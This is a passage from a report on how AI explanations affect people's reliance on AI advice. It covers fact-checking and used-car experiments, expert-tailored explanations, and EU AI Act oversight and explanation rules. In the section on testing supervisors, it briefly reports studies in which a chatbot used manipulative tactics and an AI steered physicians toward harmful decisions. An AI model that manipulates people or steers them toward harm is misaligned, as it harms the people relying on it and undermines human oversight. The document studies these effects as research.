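An interface can also show evidence beside the AI's answer, whatever the explanation contains. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people without fact-checking expertise saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty, a second also read reasons for the verdict, and a third read reasons for the AI's degree of certainty. Participants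 could open two documents on the same screen, and then chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

All three groups could tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, and the explanations made no real difference. People may have done this well because of the documents. They named the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else, and 64 percent of them opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies with links to outside pages, people opened the links in at most 28 percent of cases.

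Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. Declining a verdict was also easier here than in most experiments, because people didn't have to supply a better one.

Some participants seem to have relied on the explanations instead of checking the documents. Among those who saw no explanation, 83 percent opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the other two groups. The reduced checking did no visible harm, perhaps because the explanations referred to the same documents, but it could if an explanation misreported them. Warren and colleagues also told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable, and left out the names of the sources. Some people then took the presence of statistics as a sign of quality, though a misleading document could include statistics as easily as an honest one.

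### Splitting the advice by source

Another approach is to show how each kind of data affected the advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The AI gave an overall verdict based on photographs and specifications. Half the participants also saw what it concluded from each alone, and half of each group read rationales. The AI was right about 75 percent of the cars.

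| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without rationales | 69.9% | 60.0% | 0.27 |
| With rationales | 74.6% | 62.3% | 0.35 |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 58.1% | 0.31 |
| Verdict split by source | 74.7% | 64.2% | 0.30 |

The paper reports that rationales increased "appropriate reliance", which it defines as the share of final decisions that were correct, but did not help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The AI is right on about 75 of every 100 cars. Following 4.7 percent more of the right advice adds about 3.5 correct decisions, and following 2.3 percent more of the wrong advice removes about 0.6. People therefore make about 3 more correct decisions out of 100, mostly because they agree more often with an AI that is usually right.

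The small rise in d-prime with rationales could easily be due to chance. The group with the most information made the correct decision 66.9 percent of the time. A person who accepted every verdict without looking at the car would have scored 75 percent but caught no errors.

Splitting the verdict into separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications made people more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. The whole effect came from cars on which the two assessments agreed. On those cars, people caught 37.5 percent of the AI's errors when they saw only the overall verdict, and 25.0 percent when they could see the agreement. Showing the two assessments made almost no difference when they disagreed.

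People apparently treated agreement between the two assessments as confirmation. But both came from the same model, GPT-5.1, which could make the same mistake twice. The researchers had also chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. In the trivia tournaments, by contrast, different people had built the agents, and agreement between them was a better sign of a right answer.

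The paper suggests showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, telling people what a conflict means for reliability, or explaining the conflict itself. These ideas are reasonable, but nobody has tested them on the cars. The first would at least avoid the false reassurance.

### Fitting explanations to the person

If the same explanation helps one person and misleads another, a system could show each person the kind that suits them, or none. Some evidence supports this. Rationales affected lay people and physicians differently in the dermatology experiments, and whether text or bar charts misled people seemed to depend on how much AI experience they had. Khanna and colleagues proposed withholding explanations from the most able doctors, but their own figures don't support this when averaged correctly.

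A hospital that wanted to try this would first have to decide who is an expert. If it hid rationales from doctors with more than ten years' experience, a heart specialist with 20 years' experience would see advice about a rash without the rationale, although she might know less about skin than a junior dermatologist. Testing her knowledge of skin would be better, but even that may not predict how well she uses advice. In the trivia tournaments, skill at answering questions didn't predict skill at using the AI. Some of the strongest teams ignored good advice, some of the weakest accepted too much bad advice, and teams in the middle had the best balance. There were only nine teams, but the result is a reason not to choose explanations by exam score.

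Research offers designers little other guidance. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices, and that researchers mostly measured expertise with a single self-rating. A person's need for help also changes from case to case. The medical students who seemed to be hurt most by wrong rationales were able but unsure, and a system can't identify them from a job title. The system would also have to detect when its advice was wrong, and if it could do that, it could withhold the advice.

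Without explanations, experts would also find it harder to tell whether the model had relied on something they know to be wrong, such as the reading from the nurse's faulty glucose meter.

When a loan officer isn't shown the model's reasons, the applicant also loses out, because the officer can't pass on the reasons the applicant would need to contest a refusal. An auditor needs a record of the model's output, the explanation the officer saw, if any, and the officer's final decision. If officers see different explanations and the bank doesn't record which, the auditor can't tell whether a wrong decision followed a misleading explanation or advice with no explanation.

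A bank could avoid some of these losses by producing and storing an explanation for every case and changing only when and how the officer sees it. The officer might record his own view first, or see arguments for and against the answer, a format that did about as well as any other on the exam problems. Showing the explanation only if the officer clicks a button is riskier, because most of Chan's loan officers chose not to see one that might have revealed discrimination. A stored explanation can also be unfaithful, and an applicant who gets a false account two months after the decision may contest the wrong thing.

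### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act treats the supervisor and the affected person separately. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while using them. A supervisor must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

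Article 14 doesn't require an explanation with every answer or set a minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch. A company could therefore train its staff about automation bias, give them an override button, and still have staff who follow most wrong advice.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. The systems covered include those used in credit scoring, hiring and parts of policing. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain, clearly and meaningfully, the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. It does not have to give a faithful account of how the model reached its output.

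Someone refused a mortgage would usually have this right, but a patient often would not, because most medical AI counts as high-risk under product safety law and isn't on the list.

Both articles were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, and Article 14 was to cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing Article 14 and the other main requirements for high-risk systems, to no later than December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products. In December 2026, Article 14 doesn't apply to medical devices on either timetable, and it applies to lending and hiring only if the postponement did not become law. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, but it would postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so people may have difficulty using the right under Article 86 until those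 rules apply.

### Testing the supervisor

The law's emphasis on awareness assumes that people who know about a bias can resist it. In *AI Watchdog*, people who had learned about manipulative tactics beforehand flagged them somewhat more often but did not follow the chatbot's recommendations significantly less. The physicians in the neurocritical care study had the competence Article 26 requires, yet most made a harmful decision when the AI steered them towards one. In Jabbour's study, heat maps did not undo all the harm from biased advice.

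These results suggest that a qualified person and an explanation are not a sufficient safeguard on their own. The more hopeful results come from mazes, fact-checking and arithmetic, where people could compare the answer with something in front of them. To find out which situation its own staff are in, an organisation can mix cases with known answers into their normal work, some with right advice and some with wrong. It can then count how often staff follow each kind of advice, with and without explanations.

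Adding a second supervisor helps only if the two can make different mistakes. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Suppose each person catches 40 percent of wrong matches. If their mistakes are independent, 36 percent of wrong matches will get past both (0.6 × 0.6). If the same persuasive rationale misleads both in the same cases, 60 percent will get past them, as many as would get past one person. Showing the rationale to only one of them, or to neither until both have given a verdict, would make such shared mistakes less likely.
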